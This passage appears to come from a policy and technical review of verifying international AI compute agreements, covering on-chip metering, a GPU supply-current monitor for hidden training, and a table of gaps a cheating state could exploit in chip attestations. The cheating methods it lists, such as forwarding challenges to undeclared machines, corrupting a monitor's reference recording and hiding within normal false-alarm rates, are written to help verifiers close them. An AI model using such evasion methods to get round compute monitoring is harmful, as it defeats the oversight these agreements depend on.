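Thousands of identical blocks protect well against damage to a few of them, but they count as only one safeguard against a design error, which they would all share. The paper suggests using existing counters for domestic regulation, where companies cooperate, and guarantee processors where the state needs more assurance. According to the paper, on-chip metering as a whole still requires research and development.

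*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) is FAR.AI's summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. It concludes that attestations from hardware inside an adversary's data centre are probably not enough on their own if the adversary is a state. It recommends combining approaches "each with different trust assumptions and failure modes", including measurements from outside the chip.

### A current monitor and its reference recording

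One such measurement is the electric current a chip draws. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether this current could reveal training on a GPU whose operator had declared only inference and idle time. The study recorded 23.4 hours of current with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable. A statistical model learned the current patterns of permitted work and flagged anything that didn't match, so it needed no examples of forbidden work.

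The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained training, including training that the operator had disguised in five different ways. When Kimpson ran it as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. For similar episodes, this result rules out a miss rate above about 1.6% with 95% confidence. It is weaker evidence of how well the model would detect training by a state that has spent years looking for a better disguise.

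There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 monitored chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A single alarm is too little data for a reliable estimate, but the rate would have to be thousands of times lower before inspectors could investigate every alarm. Even one such figure is useful, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had noted in April 2026 that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

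The monitor also depends on an accurate reference recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that leaving something out of the recording causes an obvious failure. When the recording contained no idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time. Corrupting the recording can cause a silent failure. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor may learn to treat training as normal and then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work.

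The reference recording therefore belongs in State B's list, with State A as the party that could falsify it. If every chip's monitor used the same recording, corrupting it could disable them all. Even a 10% chance of this would matter far more than the monitor's 0.1% miss rate. State B could make the recording on chips it controls, or run some training afterwards to confirm that the alarm goes off. But if State B made the recording on its re-run cluster, anyone who compromised that cluster could defeat both the re-runs and the monitor.

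Kimpson's study treats all training as forbidden. In the training example, State A has declared a training run, and State B wants to know whether the chips are training a different model. The study's results don't show that current measurements could distinguish the declared training run from a different one, so the monitor would be more useful in data centres that State A has declared for inference only.

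### Where a cheating state would look

State A would look for gaps where two valid pieces of evidence describe different things. State B can look for the same gaps by checking whether all the evidence for a segment concerns the same chip, data, time, session, version, log and key.

| Same… | How State A could use a gap | Check that closes it | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip? | Forward a challenge to an undeclared machine | Compare the chip's identity with the inspectors' register | Chip keys and inspectors |
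| Data? | Prove one computation while the chip performs another | Have the chip sign a commitment to the weights in its memory, together with the hash of the proof's statement | Chip keys and approved software |
| Time? | Submit last year's run | Set the order of the training data with a new random number, and have the chip sign a fresh challenge after each segment | Chip keys, approved software and proofs |
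| Session? | Reuse a signed message from another run | Put a session identifier and a purpose tag in every signed message | Chip keys and approved software |
| Version? | Reinstall firmware with a known flaw | Set a minimum version and tie each chip's key to its firmware | Chip keys and boot code |
| Log? | Show readers different histories | Compare tree heads, require witnesses to cosign them, and include the log's root in each report | Readers and witnesses |
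| Key? | Sign with a key taken from a chip | Guard the servers from before registration, and compare the reports with evidence that needs no chip key | Guards and outside sensors |

The checks on the chip, data, time, session and version all use the same key, so a stolen key would undermine all five. State B should therefore spend more on guards and outside measurements than on a sixth check that uses that key.

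Every check that State B requires can also reject honest work. If each of the seven checks wrongly rejects 0.1% of segments, and these errors are independent, about seven of the 1,000 segments will fail at least one check. Pausing all 10,000 chips for a day to investigate each failure would lose 1.68 million chip-hours, almost 12% of the run. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a request for clarification or a focused investigation, before demanding a pause.

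Repeating a failed check takes fewer resources, but State B has to count every attempt, as it does with repeated proofs. It should use the second attempt to find out why the first failed.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. Cankaya's design relies on State A fearing that even one detected violation would expose it, but State A can blame a failed check on a software bug or a cosmic ray. The states would need to agree on a procedure for deciding whether a failure was accidental or deliberate, which the draft leaves for later. One reader of the draft warned that a cheater could stay within the normal rate of false alarms and let the verifier get used to dismissing them.

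For example, suppose honest faults cause an average of five failed checks a day, and State B investigates only when there are more than ten. If cheating adds an average of one failure a day, the total exceeds ten on about 4% of days, compared with 1.4% when State A is honest. State B would struggle to notice this from day to day. Over 60 days, it would expect 300 failures from an honest State A and 360 from a cheating one, a gap about 3.5 times the usual random variation. But State B can use this total only if earlier tests have established the honest rate precisely. If the honest rate could be anywhere from four to six a day, 360 failures could come from an honest State A.
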